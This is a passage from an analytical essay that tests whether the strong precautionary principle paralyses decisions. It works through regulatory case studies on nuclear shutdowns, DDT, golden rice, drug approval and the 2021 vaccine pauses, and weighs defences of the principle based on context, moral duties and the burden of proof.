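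Leaving out such benefits can make a regulation that saves lives appear to cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a limit on sulfur dioxide from power plants would cost $150 million a year and prevent 8 deaths. If every $15 million in costs leads to one death, the limit would cause 10 deaths, so it would appear to cause a net 2 deaths a year. But suppose some plants comply by switching from coal to natural gas, which also reduces other pollutants. If that prevents 5 more deaths, the limit saves a net 3 lives a year. These figures are invented, but the EPA did expect its sulfur dioxide and ozone rules to move some plants from coal to gas, which releases about 45 percent less carbon dioxide for the same energy.

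Regulations can also have side benefits. The economist Dallas Burtraw and colleagues modeled a US tax of $25 per metric ton of carbon and found that it would bring benefits of $13 to $14 per ton from reductions in ordinary air pollution. About $8 of this came from lower nitrogen oxide emissions, and the rest came from firms spending less on pollution controls. These benefits would cover just over half the cost of even the most expensive carbon cuts, before counting any effect on the climate.

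Graham and Wiener had considered such "coincident risk reductions" and thought them less common than countervailing risks. They argued that organized groups press governments to move risks onto people who have no voice in the decision, while no similar pressure leads governments to produce unplanned benefits. They also expected officials to trim any benefits for which the recipients had given nothing in return. Rascoff and Revesz reply that this reasoning applies only where a risk moves to other people, which leaves out offsets and substitutions. They add that opposing groups usually contest regulations, so officials hear from more than one side, and that some benefits cannot be trimmed, such as the drop in carbon dioxide emissions when a power plant burns less coal.

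Rascoff and Revesz's reply weakens Graham and Wiener's explanation but doesn't show that ancillary benefits are as common as ancillary risks. They often write that there is "no reason to believe" the benefits are rarer, and they concede that they have no example of a benefit that mirrors the lulling effect. Neither pair took a representative sample of regulations and counted both the harmful and the beneficial side effects.

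### How much premise 2 requires

Premise 2 could mean only that every option has some plausible risk of serious harm, or also that the risks are roughly equal in size and in the evidence behind them. The paralysis objection requires only the weaker claim, because the strong precautionary principle ignores the relative size of the risks. The extra skin cancers from cleaner air may be very few, but if they are plausible and count as serious, the strong principle forbids the tighter ozone limit. Randall's complaint that Sunstein assumes the risks are about equal therefore does not affect the argument against the strong principle. It does affect any suggestion that the choice itself is hard, since the EPA compared the two risks and had no difficulty choosing.

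Counting ancillary benefits does not solve the strong version's problem either. In the sulfur dioxide example, the limit would prevent 13 deaths and cause 10, and a rule that forbids plausible serious harm would still prohibit it because of the 10. The benefits also strengthen the case against doing nothing, because rejecting the limit would mean failing to save the 5 additional lives. Rascoff and Revesz's argument is a much better reply to Cross, who claimed that precaution does more harm than good.

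Even so, the weaker claim has to be true of every option. The examples of asbestos, ozone, lead and cars make it likely that banning a useful, widely used product will create some serious risk, but they cannot show that every restriction does. Only the cost argument is general enough for that, and its causal evidence is the least secure. It also gets weaker as restrictions get cheaper. At $15 million per induced death, a rule costing $1 million a year would cause one death every 15 years, which officials might reasonably not call a serious harm.

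Governments can sometimes also design a safer option. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission declined to ban the solvent methylene chloride because manufacturers might switch to something worse, the Consumer Federation of America argued that it should regulate the substitutes too. A court rejected the argument in 1989, but the proposal is sensible in principle, and so is moving the cost of a rule away from poor people. Each change removes one countervailing risk but may add another. For instance, regulating every substitute for a solvent costs more and may leave people without a product they need. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for large restrictions on things many people depend on, but unproven for small ones.

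## Which precautionary restrictions are said to have backfired, and did they?

Critics of precaution usually argue from cases, most often restrictions on things that millions of people depend on, such as electricity, insecticides, staple crops and medicines. A restriction backfires if it causes more harm than it prevents. This is harder to establish than the plausible risk in premise 2, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the restriction.

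### Nuclear closures in Japan and Germany

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Over the next fourteen months the country's other reactors stopped for routine inspections, and the authorities did not let them restart. Apart from two reactors that ran for about a year, Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015, because operators first had to meet new safety standards. That requirement put the burden of proof on the operators, which is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle.

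Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied how Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident affected electricity prices and deaths from cold. Utilities switched to imported fossil fuels and raised their prices, by more than a third in some regions. Households then used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather. The researchers could compare regions because prices rose by different amounts, depending on how much each region had relied on nuclear power. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities that hold 28 percent of Japan's population. An earlier count had attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima. The researchers concluded that closing the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident had.

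The comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown backfired, because keeping the other reactors running would not have undone the accident. The 1,280 deaths, or 320 a year, should be weighed against the deaths that further accidents would have caused, multiplied by the chance of those accidents. Suppose another accident would have killed about as many people as the Fukushima evacuation. The shutdown would then have had to prevent one every four years to save as many lives as it took. Japan had seen one in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power, so on those assumptions the shutdown clearly backfired. But if an accident were a hundred times as deadly, preventing one about every 385 years would be enough. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people as far as 250 kilometers away, including in Tokyo, might have had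 to leave. Whether the shutdown backfired depends on how likely such an accident was, and nobody can work that out from deaths in cold weather.

The evacuation was also a precaution. According to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* (2019), no deaths had been recorded as a direct result of the accident. So the comparison is between the side effects of two protective measures. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi published the study in a journal as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021) and dropped the comparison from the abstract. Other research supports the mechanism. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), found that Japan's campaigns to save electricity raised deaths on extremely hot days because people used less air conditioning.

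Days after the Fukushima accident, on March 15, 2011, Germany's government permanently shut about 40 percent of the country's nuclear plants, and it planned to close the rest by 2022. *Nonparametric Testing for Differences in Electricity Prices* (2017) linked the shutdown to a change in electricity prices. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data on power plants and a machine learning model to estimate how plants would have operated without the closures. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, and it put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

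In their working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated a higher figure than the published range, about $12 billion a year, with over 70 percent of it from deaths. The early abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), gives 1,100 excess deaths a year, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million for each death. Such estimates depend heavily on the value researchers assign to a life and on how deadly they assume air pollution to be, but even the low end of the published range is large.

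Unlike the Japanese study, the German one compared this cost with the risk that the closures removed. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to "significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident" to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports their conclusion. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then worth about €175 billion. To justify a phase-out costing €3 billion to €8 billion a year, Germany would have had to expect an accident that costly every 20 to 60 years from the plants it closed.

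Defenders of the phase-out can answer that Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and that the danger came from coal plants, which it could also have restricted. This shifts some of the blame, but the government closed the reactors knowing that the coal plants were there. Defenders can also say that average losses are the wrong measure for a disaster that could make a region uninhabitable. That is a serious argument, but those who make it concede that the closures probably caused deaths in an ordinary year. Of the five cases, Germany's is the best evidence of a backfire.

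The claim that precaution backfired is much weaker for the United States. John Graham argued that precaution after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 amounted to a moratorium on new reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reply that utilities were already pulling back from nuclear power before the accident. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned nuclear projects and cancelled nine, mostly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast.

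### DDT and malaria

The insecticide DDT persists in the environment, accumulates in food chains and thins the eggshells of birds of prey. The EPA ended almost all use of it on American farms in 1972. Sunstein and many other critics argue that bans on DDT deprived poor countries of one of their best weapons against malaria.

This claim confuses two uses of DDT. Farmers sprayed large quantities over fields, while malaria programs put small amounts on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after feeding. The American order exempted public health uses and still allowed American companies to export DDT. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricts DDT worldwide but lets countries spray it against insects that carry disease.

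Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, is often cited as an example. Spraying DDT there helped cut malaria from millions of cases a year in the 1940s to 17 recorded cases in 1963, and by 1969 the country recorded more than half a million. But the government had cut back spraying in 1964, eight years before the American ban, because it thought it had nearly eliminated the disease. Later, mosquitoes on the island became resistant to DDT. Heavy use on farms speeds up resistance by exposing far more insects to the chemical, so farm bans may have helped malaria programs elsewhere by keeping DDT effective for longer.

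South Africa is a much better example for the critics. In 1996 its malaria program replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another class of insecticide, partly because of environmental objections. A mosquito species that DDT had driven out then returned, and it was resistant to pyrethroids. Recorded malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-affected province, went back to DDT that year. *Impact of DDT Re-introduction on Malaria Transmission in KwaZulu-Natal* (Maharaj et al., 2005) reported that cases there fell from about 42,000 in 2000 to about 3,400 in 2002.

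A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of DDT, because at about the same time the province replaced a malaria drug that had stopped working and a joint program began spraying across the border in Mozambique. But DDT killed the resistant mosquito, so bringing it back probably helped. Pressure against indoor spraying therefore probably caused additional deaths in South Africa for about four years. Nobody has shown that the farm bans caused a similar resurgence.

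### Golden rice and other modified crops

Golden rice is genetically modified so that its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists developed it hoping to help people who eat little besides rice. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization data that vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

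In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve golden rice for commercial growing. In April 2024, after Greenpeace and other opponents sued, the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit. It also blocked Bt eggplant, which produces a bacterial protein that kills a common pest. The court reasoned that scientists disagreed about both crops and that this uncertainty raised potentially grave threats to people and the environment. It barred commercial growing until government agencies submitted "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements".

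*Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024), an opinion piece from the Genetic Literacy Project, reports that the court relied on Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and accuses the court of misreading it. The complaint seems fair, since Rio requires nobody to prove that anything is safe. The court cited a weak version of the principle but applied a strong one. This matters because defenders often say that critics attack a principle no government follows.

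PhilRice, the government institute that helped develop the rice, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, and the case went on for years. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (December 2025) reported that the Court was still reviewing the decision, that the ban remained in force, and that government projects to support the two crops had stopped. Four provinces or islands had their own bans on growing modified crops. Meanwhile, farmers were planting 741,000 hectares of modified corn, up from about 11,000 two decades earlier, so the country was cautious about some modified crops and not others.

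In June 2026, Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reported that regulators had approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, and that MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, wanted them to suspend the approval. The article also mentions Supreme Court rulings in the golden rice and eggplant cases, but the last clear account of the appeal is from December 2025.

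In an earlier case, Philippine regulators permitted field trials of Bt eggplant in 2010, and the Supreme Court permanently stopped them in 2015, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The court later reversed itself because the trials were already over and the permits had expired, as PhilRice's *SC reverses ruling on Bt 'talong' tests* explains, so the reversal did not settle whether the plant was safe. In 2026, England's High Court found the country's light-touch rules for gene-edited crops unlawful. According to The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful*, officials had misinformed the minister about his powers, so the ruling was about how the government made the decision, not about evidence of danger.

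In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing golden rice in India had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over a decade, assuming the crop could have been available from about 2000. They also calculated that the delay would have made sense only if the government believed the crop carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year.

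The main objection to estimates of the harm from delaying golden rice is that they start too early. The first golden rice, announced in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and scientists did not publish a much richer version until 2005. Breeders then struggled to get the trait into varieties farmers would want to grow. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in *Disembedding Grain* (2016) that the rice was late in the Philippines mainly because it was not ready, and that its test plots yielded less than local varieties. Activists did destroy one test field in 2013, but that can't explain a delay of many years. Other programs were also reducing the need for golden rice. Among young Filipino children, vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to about 15 percent in 2008, while the government was giving out supplements.

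Since 2021 the "not ready" reply has become much weaker. The developers had a variety with a permit, and the court stopped it. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found the rice safe to eat. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by a committee of the American National Academies of Sciences, had found no solid evidence that approved modified crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The court's ban has therefore probably done some harm, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. That depends on how many families would have bought the rice and how many of them were short of vitamin A, and the World Health Organization's global figures don't measure either.

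### Slow approval of new drugs

American law has required manufacturers to show that new drugs are safe since 1938. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required them to prove that their drugs work. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He estimated the value of the missing drugs from what people had been willing to pay for earlier ones. By his calculation, this loss far outweighed the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs, and the net effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on medicines.

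Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law, but drug research became less productive in Britain as well. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the American decline was much steeper, which suggests that regulation explains some of it. Peltzman's way of valuing drugs is also open to doubt, because it assumes that doctors and patients could tell which ones worked. By 1984, a government review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 had ruled on nearly all of 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, about 31 percent, ineffective.

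Peltzman's study is also difficult to use against precaution because the 1962 requirement he blamed protects patients mainly from drugs that do not work, while the precautionary principle is about preventing harm. The study is better evidence that demanding proof is expensive than that demanding proof of safety backfires.

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and use the money to review applications faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their deliberately extreme estimate of the harm from drugs that the agency approved faster and later withdrew was about 56,000 years of life lost. Even if the harm was that high, patients had a net gain of at least 84,000 years of life.

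Faster drug review still has drawbacks. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Fees from drug companies let the agency hire more reviewers without requiring less evidence, which may be why the gains from speed were so large. Those gains don't show that the agency should lower its standards.

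Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the chance that would minimize the total harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, it was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer it was only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. By this reckoning the FDA's usual standard is far too cautious for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer, so whether precaution backfires depends on what happens to patients who go without the drug.

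### The vaccine pauses of 2021

In March 2021, more than a dozen European countries stopped giving AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of rare and dangerous blood clots. The European Medicines Agency said on March 18 that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and most of the countries resumed within days. By April 4, European regulators had received 222 reports of the most worrying clots among about 34 million vaccinated people, or roughly one in 150,000.

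American agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on April 13, 2021, after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later, when they had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about eight million doses.

Critics said that pausing AstraZeneca vaccinations would kill more people than the clots. Davide Faranda and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting Vaccination Policies Can Greatly Spread SARS-CoV-2*, simulated the epidemic in France and Italy with and without the injections. Even under their worst assumptions about side effects, interrupting the injections led to many more deaths in the simulations than the clots would have, though they presented these as order-of-magnitude estimates. The result also depends on how long the interruption lasts and what happens to the unused doses, since a country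 that pauses for a few days can give them the following week.

The pauses might also have scared people off vaccination long after the injections resumed. In a YouGov poll soon afterward, 61 percent of French respondents and 55 percent of Germans considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, much higher shares than a month earlier. But people were also reading about the clots, and a poll cannot show how many would have lost confidence if the injections had continued. Trust might have fallen even further if governments had carried on and the link had then proved real.

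The link between the vaccine and the clots was real, and scientists traced it to an immune reaction. The pauses gave doctors time to learn that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these ones worse. Whether the vaccine was worth the risk depended mostly on age. In April 2021 the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge estimated how many intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent, and how many serious clots it would cause, over sixteen weeks among people with little exposure to the virus. Per 100,000 people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 clots. Per 100,000 people in their sixties, it would prevent 14.1 admissions and cause 0.2 clots. On these figures, a pause for young adults was reasonable where alternatives were available. Stopping injections for older people almost certainly did more harm than good, though the harm was probably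 small in countries that resumed within days.

### How often do false alarms happen?

Five other cases might give a very different picture. The most thorough attempt at a count is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). It checked 88 cases that critics had described as false positives, meaning restrictions on things that turned out to be harmless, against scientific reviews. A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

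Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner later listed all 88, which fall into these groups.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
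| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four were saccharin, food irradiation, the 1976 swine flu vaccination program, and the US Department of Agriculture's 1971 decision to have more corn planted for fear that a crop disease would return. Saccharin only had to carry a warning label, after studies found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think the mechanism is irrelevant to humans. Regulators were slow to approve irradiated food, although international reviews had found it safe to eat since the early 1980s. In the other two cases, officials tried to protect the public by expanding an activity rather than restricting one, and the swine flu program went badly.

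In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one soldier died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." About 40 million people were vaccinated. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was much more common among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the program, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible on the evidence at the time. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, but officials rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long.

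Hansen and Tickner concluded from the count that "fear of false positives is misplaced", which goes well beyond the evidence. The 88 cases are a sample of complaints, not of regulations, so four in 88 is not an error rate for regulators. It is not a fair error rate for the critics either, because the evidence in 32 cases was still unsettled. Among the cases in which Hansen and his co-authors judged the risk to be either real or absent, 28 risks were real and four were false, or one error in eight. That share could rise or fall as scientists settle the rest.

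In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the reviewers had called many risks real when no one had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said they had treated cautious upper-bound assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Some of the labels look strange. The list puts the flame retardant Tris under alarms that regulators did not act on, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned children's clothing treated with it in 1977, before a court overturned the ban. Hansen and Tickner themselves accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

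A more basic problem is that the definition of a false positive leaves out backfires in which restricting a real danger does more harm than good. The list classifies DDT as a real risk, which it was for birds, but that classification tells us little about malaria in South Africa. Nuclear power is listed among the cases where critics considered only some of the risks, and modified crops among those where the evidence is unsettled. Europe's vaccine pauses responded to a genuine side effect, so they would not qualify either. None of this section's five cases would count as a false positive, regardless of the number of deaths.

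The nitrite case is an example of a good response to a trade-off. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators decided against a ban because it would make botulism more likely. In 1978 they required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within a year almost all bacon had no measurable levels of the compounds. A strict reading of the strong precautionary principle would have forbidden this solution too, because some risk remained.

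### Ignored warnings and the transatlantic comparison

The European Environment Agency, an advisory body of the European Union, has collected errors of the opposite kind in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) and a second volume (2013), which includes Hansen and Tickner's chapter. Most of the case studies are false negatives, real dangers that governments left unrestricted despite warnings. The first volume includes asbestos, which a British factory inspector reported as harmful in 1898 and which Britain did not ban completely until 1999. It cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when the link to a deadly cancer was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

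That is many times the number of deaths that Neidell and his co-authors attributed to Japan's shutdown. But comparing the worst examples on each side doesn't tell us which kind of error is more common or does more harm overall. The first volume covers cases chosen because the warnings turned out to be right. Its editors did ask industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable, which may reflect their criteria as much as a lack of such cases.

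*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and others, compares the United States with Europe more systematically. Many people believed, mostly because of disputes over hormones in beef and genetically modified crops, that Europe had become the more precautionary of the two since the 1990s. One study in the book drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000 and scored how strictly each side had regulated them between 1970 and 2004. Overall the two were about equally strict, with a slight shift toward greater European strictness. The United States was stricter about some risks, such as fine particles in the air, and Europe about others.

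This fits Sunstein's claim that governments are precautionary about some risks and not others. It is also evidence against any simple account in which a continent devoted to precaution suffers for it. But the scores measure how strict the rules were, not whether they saved lives. No one has yet taken a random sample of restrictions, estimated the deaths each caused and prevented, and reported how many did net harm.

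### Why backfire stories are easy to tell

The economist Albert Hirschman studied arguments of this kind in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of reform had relied for two centuries on the "perversity" thesis, the claim that an attempt to improve something will make it worse. Critics of the French Revolution said that the pursuit of liberty would end in tyranny, and critics of poor relief said that it would create more poverty. The claim is attractive because it lets a speaker share the reformers' goal while opposing their proposals. It is also pleasingly ironic, and a speaker can make it by describing a single chain of causes.

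Stories of precautions backfiring are particularly easy to find. When a restriction works, the people it saves don't know they were saved, and nobody writes about the accident that did not happen. A harmful restriction may have identifiable victims, or at least an estimate of their number, as with the extra road deaths after September 11, 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying. People also tend to drop the qualifications when they retell these stories. World Nuclear News, which the nuclear industry's trade association runs, put "more harm than good" in its headline about the Japanese study, although the comparison with evacuation deaths could not show that.

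Hirschman thought perverse effects were real but less common than people who used the argument claimed. He was just as critical of reformers who warned that disaster would follow unless society acted at once. He thought both sides should accept that acting and not acting each carry risks, and that nobody can know these risks in advance with the certainty that alarmists claim.

His account explains why people repeat the mostly false story that an American ban on DDT killed millions. It gives no reason to doubt the German estimates, which are based on the hourly output of power plants. Challenging them would require better data or a different view of catastrophic accidents.

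## Do context, the duty not to harm, or the burden of proof answer the charge?

Germany's reactor closures probably caused deaths every year, but a defender of the strong version can accept that and still deny that the principle condemns the closures. Several defenders argue that the principle applies to dangerous activities, not to the measures governments take against them. They therefore reject premise 3, which applies the same rule to restricting an activity and to doing nothing about it. Without that premise, running the reactors breaks the rule but closing them does not. These defenders must still justify treating the two options differently when people may die either way.

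### Precaution against what?

Sandin argues that every precaution is taken against a particular danger, which the context identifies. In his antibiotics example, the surgeon is guarding against infection, not resistant bacteria, so the principle does not both require and forbid the prescription. He thought Harris and Holm reached their paradox by taking the principle too literally. In his view, a usable version specifies the threat, the evidence that triggers the principle and the action it requires.

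Holm replied that the formula he and Harris attacked already specified all of these. He also doubted that something nobody may take literally should be called a principle, and suggested "rules of thumb" instead. Sandin had cited the European Commission's view that officials were getting better at applying the principle with practice. Holm considered the Commission an unreliable source on this because the European Union was relying on the principle in trade disputes at the time.

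He also argued that specifying the threat would not stop the regress over genetically modified plants. Even if the principle covered only damage to the environment, it would still have blocked every step, because scientists already suspected such damage before the first experiment.

Holm is right about the regress, but a regress is not a contradiction. Narrowing the threat does remove the contradiction, because the rule then no longer covers the people who go hungry without the crops. Holm's conclusion that "no amount of context can ever make the incoherent coherent" is therefore too strong.

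Steel sees no justification for narrowing the context of a decision so that it excludes plausible and serious side effects of the decision itself. A health service deciding how doctors should prescribe antibiotics, for example, has to consider resistance. Steel also argues that Sandin's reply helps critics like Sunstein, who think the principle appears to work only because people fixate on one threat at a time.

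Context also doesn't settle which option is the precaution. Closing a reactor guards against a meltdown, but keeping it open guards against smoke from coal burned in its place. Someone has to choose which danger supplies the context before applying the principle, and that choice determines the outcome.

A defender might answer that institutions determine the relevant context. A nuclear safety agency has authority over reactors and none over coal plants, so its context is radiation. The EPA took a similar position in the ozone case, when it claimed the law allowed it to consider only a pollutant's harmful effects. Dividing the work among agencies makes sense as long as someone compares the dangers, but the strong version of the principle is supposed to guide that person too.

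Sandin had earlier taken a wider view with Peterson and colleagues in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002), which discussed a poor country that restricts pesticides to protect the environment and so risks crop failure and famine. They blamed the conflict on framing the decision too narrowly, which can mislead people whatever decision rule they use. They proposed applying the principle to precautionary measures as well.

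Anyone who proposes that remedy concedes premise 3, and the remedy does not work for the strong version. Framing the problem more broadly improves the advice that other rules give. For example, someone who maximizes expected benefit can then compare the famine with the environmental damage and choose. But under the strong version, the broader frame produces the paralysis, because the principle then forbids both spraying and not spraying.

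### Is causing harm worse than failing to prevent it?

Other defenders give a moral reason for treating activities and restrictions differently. Philosophers distinguish negative duties to refrain from harm from positive duties to do good. Many people think negative duties are weightier, so that murdering someone is worse than failing to rescue them. According to Steel, the philosophers John Weckert and James Moor use this distinction to answer the charge of incoherence. A company that poisons people with a chemical breaks a negative duty, while a society that forgoes the chemical's benefits has, at worst, failed to do some good.

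Stephen John, in *How to take deontological concerns seriously in risk–cost–benefit analysis*, divides the outcomes of a policy into good, normal bad and special bad ones. He thinks either the consequences themselves or our moral duties could justify the division. The precautionary principle then lowers the standard of evidence for linking a policy to a special bad outcome. This lower standard helps against the paralysis objection only if the harms that restrictions cause are normal ones. Higher prices might qualify, but deaths from coal smoke seem as bad as deaths from radiation.

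Steel, citing Christian Munthe, objects that regulating is also an act. When an agency bans a chemical and people turn to a more dangerous one, the agency has helped to cause the resulting harm. It has a negative duty not to cause such harm, but it imposed the ban to fulfil a positive duty to protect the public. If negative duties carry more weight, the distinction between the two kinds of duty counts against the ban.

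Steel's objection treats the government like a private person deciding whether to help a stranger. Many people would say a state has a special duty to stop its citizens from harming one another. When the police stop a man from dumping poison into his neighbor's well, they are enforcing the neighbor's right not to be poisoned, and the man loses only a convenience he had no right to. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, relies on a similar idea. He defends strong precaution partly by appealing to the moral obligations of firms that profit from exposing the public to hazards, and he points out that people harmed by chemicals often never consented to the risk or even knew of it. On this view, the state is enforcing the firm's duty not to harm, so the objection is much weaker.

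The repaired argument is strongest when one group imposes a danger on another and a restriction takes from the first group only what it gained by doing so. A factory that saves money by releasing a toxic solvent over a town is a clear example. Many disputed cases are different. A cancer patient who might benefit from a new drug would also bear its risks, and so would a child who might benefit from eating golden rice. Much of the arsenic in American drinking water occurs naturally, so limiting it is closer to rescuing people than to stopping someone from harming them.

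Nuclear power is an even harder case for this argument. When Germany closed its reactors, the operators of coal plants exposed other people to more pollution. If the state has a special duty to stop people from harming one another, that duty covers coal plants as well as reactors, and one of the harms continues whether Germany keeps its reactors or closes them. Germany could have restricted both, but electricity would have been scarcer and more expensive, and high electricity prices contributed to deaths from cold in Japan.

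Defenders also have to decide how much more weight to give the duty not to harm. If it always takes priority, the contradiction disappears, because the state must restrict the harmful activity whatever the restriction does. But the state would then have to impose a ban that prevented one death and caused a thousand. A more moderate defender could count a death from pollution as somewhat worse than a death from the cost of regulation. In the invented sulfur dioxide example, the limit prevented 8 deaths from pollution and caused 10 through its cost, so it would be justified if each pollution death counted more than 1.25 times as much as each death from the cost. That moral view is reasonable, but it requires weighing deaths against one another. A follower of the strong version can't use the discount, because a plausible risk of 10 deaths is serious even at a reduced weight.

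### Can a default paralyze anyone?

Sachs's main defense is that strong precaution is a default that evidence can overturn. Under his definition, regulation applies presumptively when an activity or product poses serious threats to health or the environment, and the proponent of the activity or product has the burden of overcoming that presumption. The regulation need not be a ban. A legislature might require only a warning label or limit where the activity takes place. Legislators also decide what the proponent must prove, which might be that the activity poses no substantial risk, that it meets set safety standards, or that its benefits outweigh its harms.

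Sachs thinks Sunstein's version of the strong principle is a caricature, and notes that Sunstein called it perhaps "a position that no one is ultimately willing to hold". But evidence can overturn the presumption against an activity under Sunstein's version too, so his version and Sachs's differ mainly in how much the activity's proponent must show.

Sachs's best evidence is that some American laws already work this way. Selling a new drug without the FDA's approval is a crime. Pesticide manufacturers must show that their products work without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and the EPA asks them for more than 100 studies and tests. Sachs finds the same pattern in permits for power plants and hazardous waste sites. The United States has licensed drugs for decades while building what he calls the most innovative pharmaceutical industry in the world. Officials in these programs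 are often slow, but they do reach decisions.

Licensing laws avoid paralysis because they give one answer for each state of the evidence. A company with no data must keep its drug off the market, and a company whose data meet the standard may sell it. The strong version of the precautionary principle, applied to both sides, would also require someone to show that patients could safely do without the drug before it could be kept off the market. Licensing laws put no such burden on the regulator, so premise 3 does not hold for them at all.

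They also relax premise 1. The FDA approves drugs with dangerous side effects if the benefits are large enough, and under the pesticide statute, whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on economic and social benefits. The law lets companies give unapproved drugs to volunteers, usually a small number at first, to gather the evidence. Without that exception, drug research would face the infinite regress that Harris and Holm described.

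Whether to have a licensing system at all is a separate decision. Sunstein asked whether it is more precautionary to require extensive testing before a drug goes on sale or to do the opposite, since delay can also lead to deaths. Congress couldn't use the licensing rule to settle this, because it had to choose the rule first. If Congress had applied the strong version of the principle equally to licensing and to having no licensing, it would have had to reject both.

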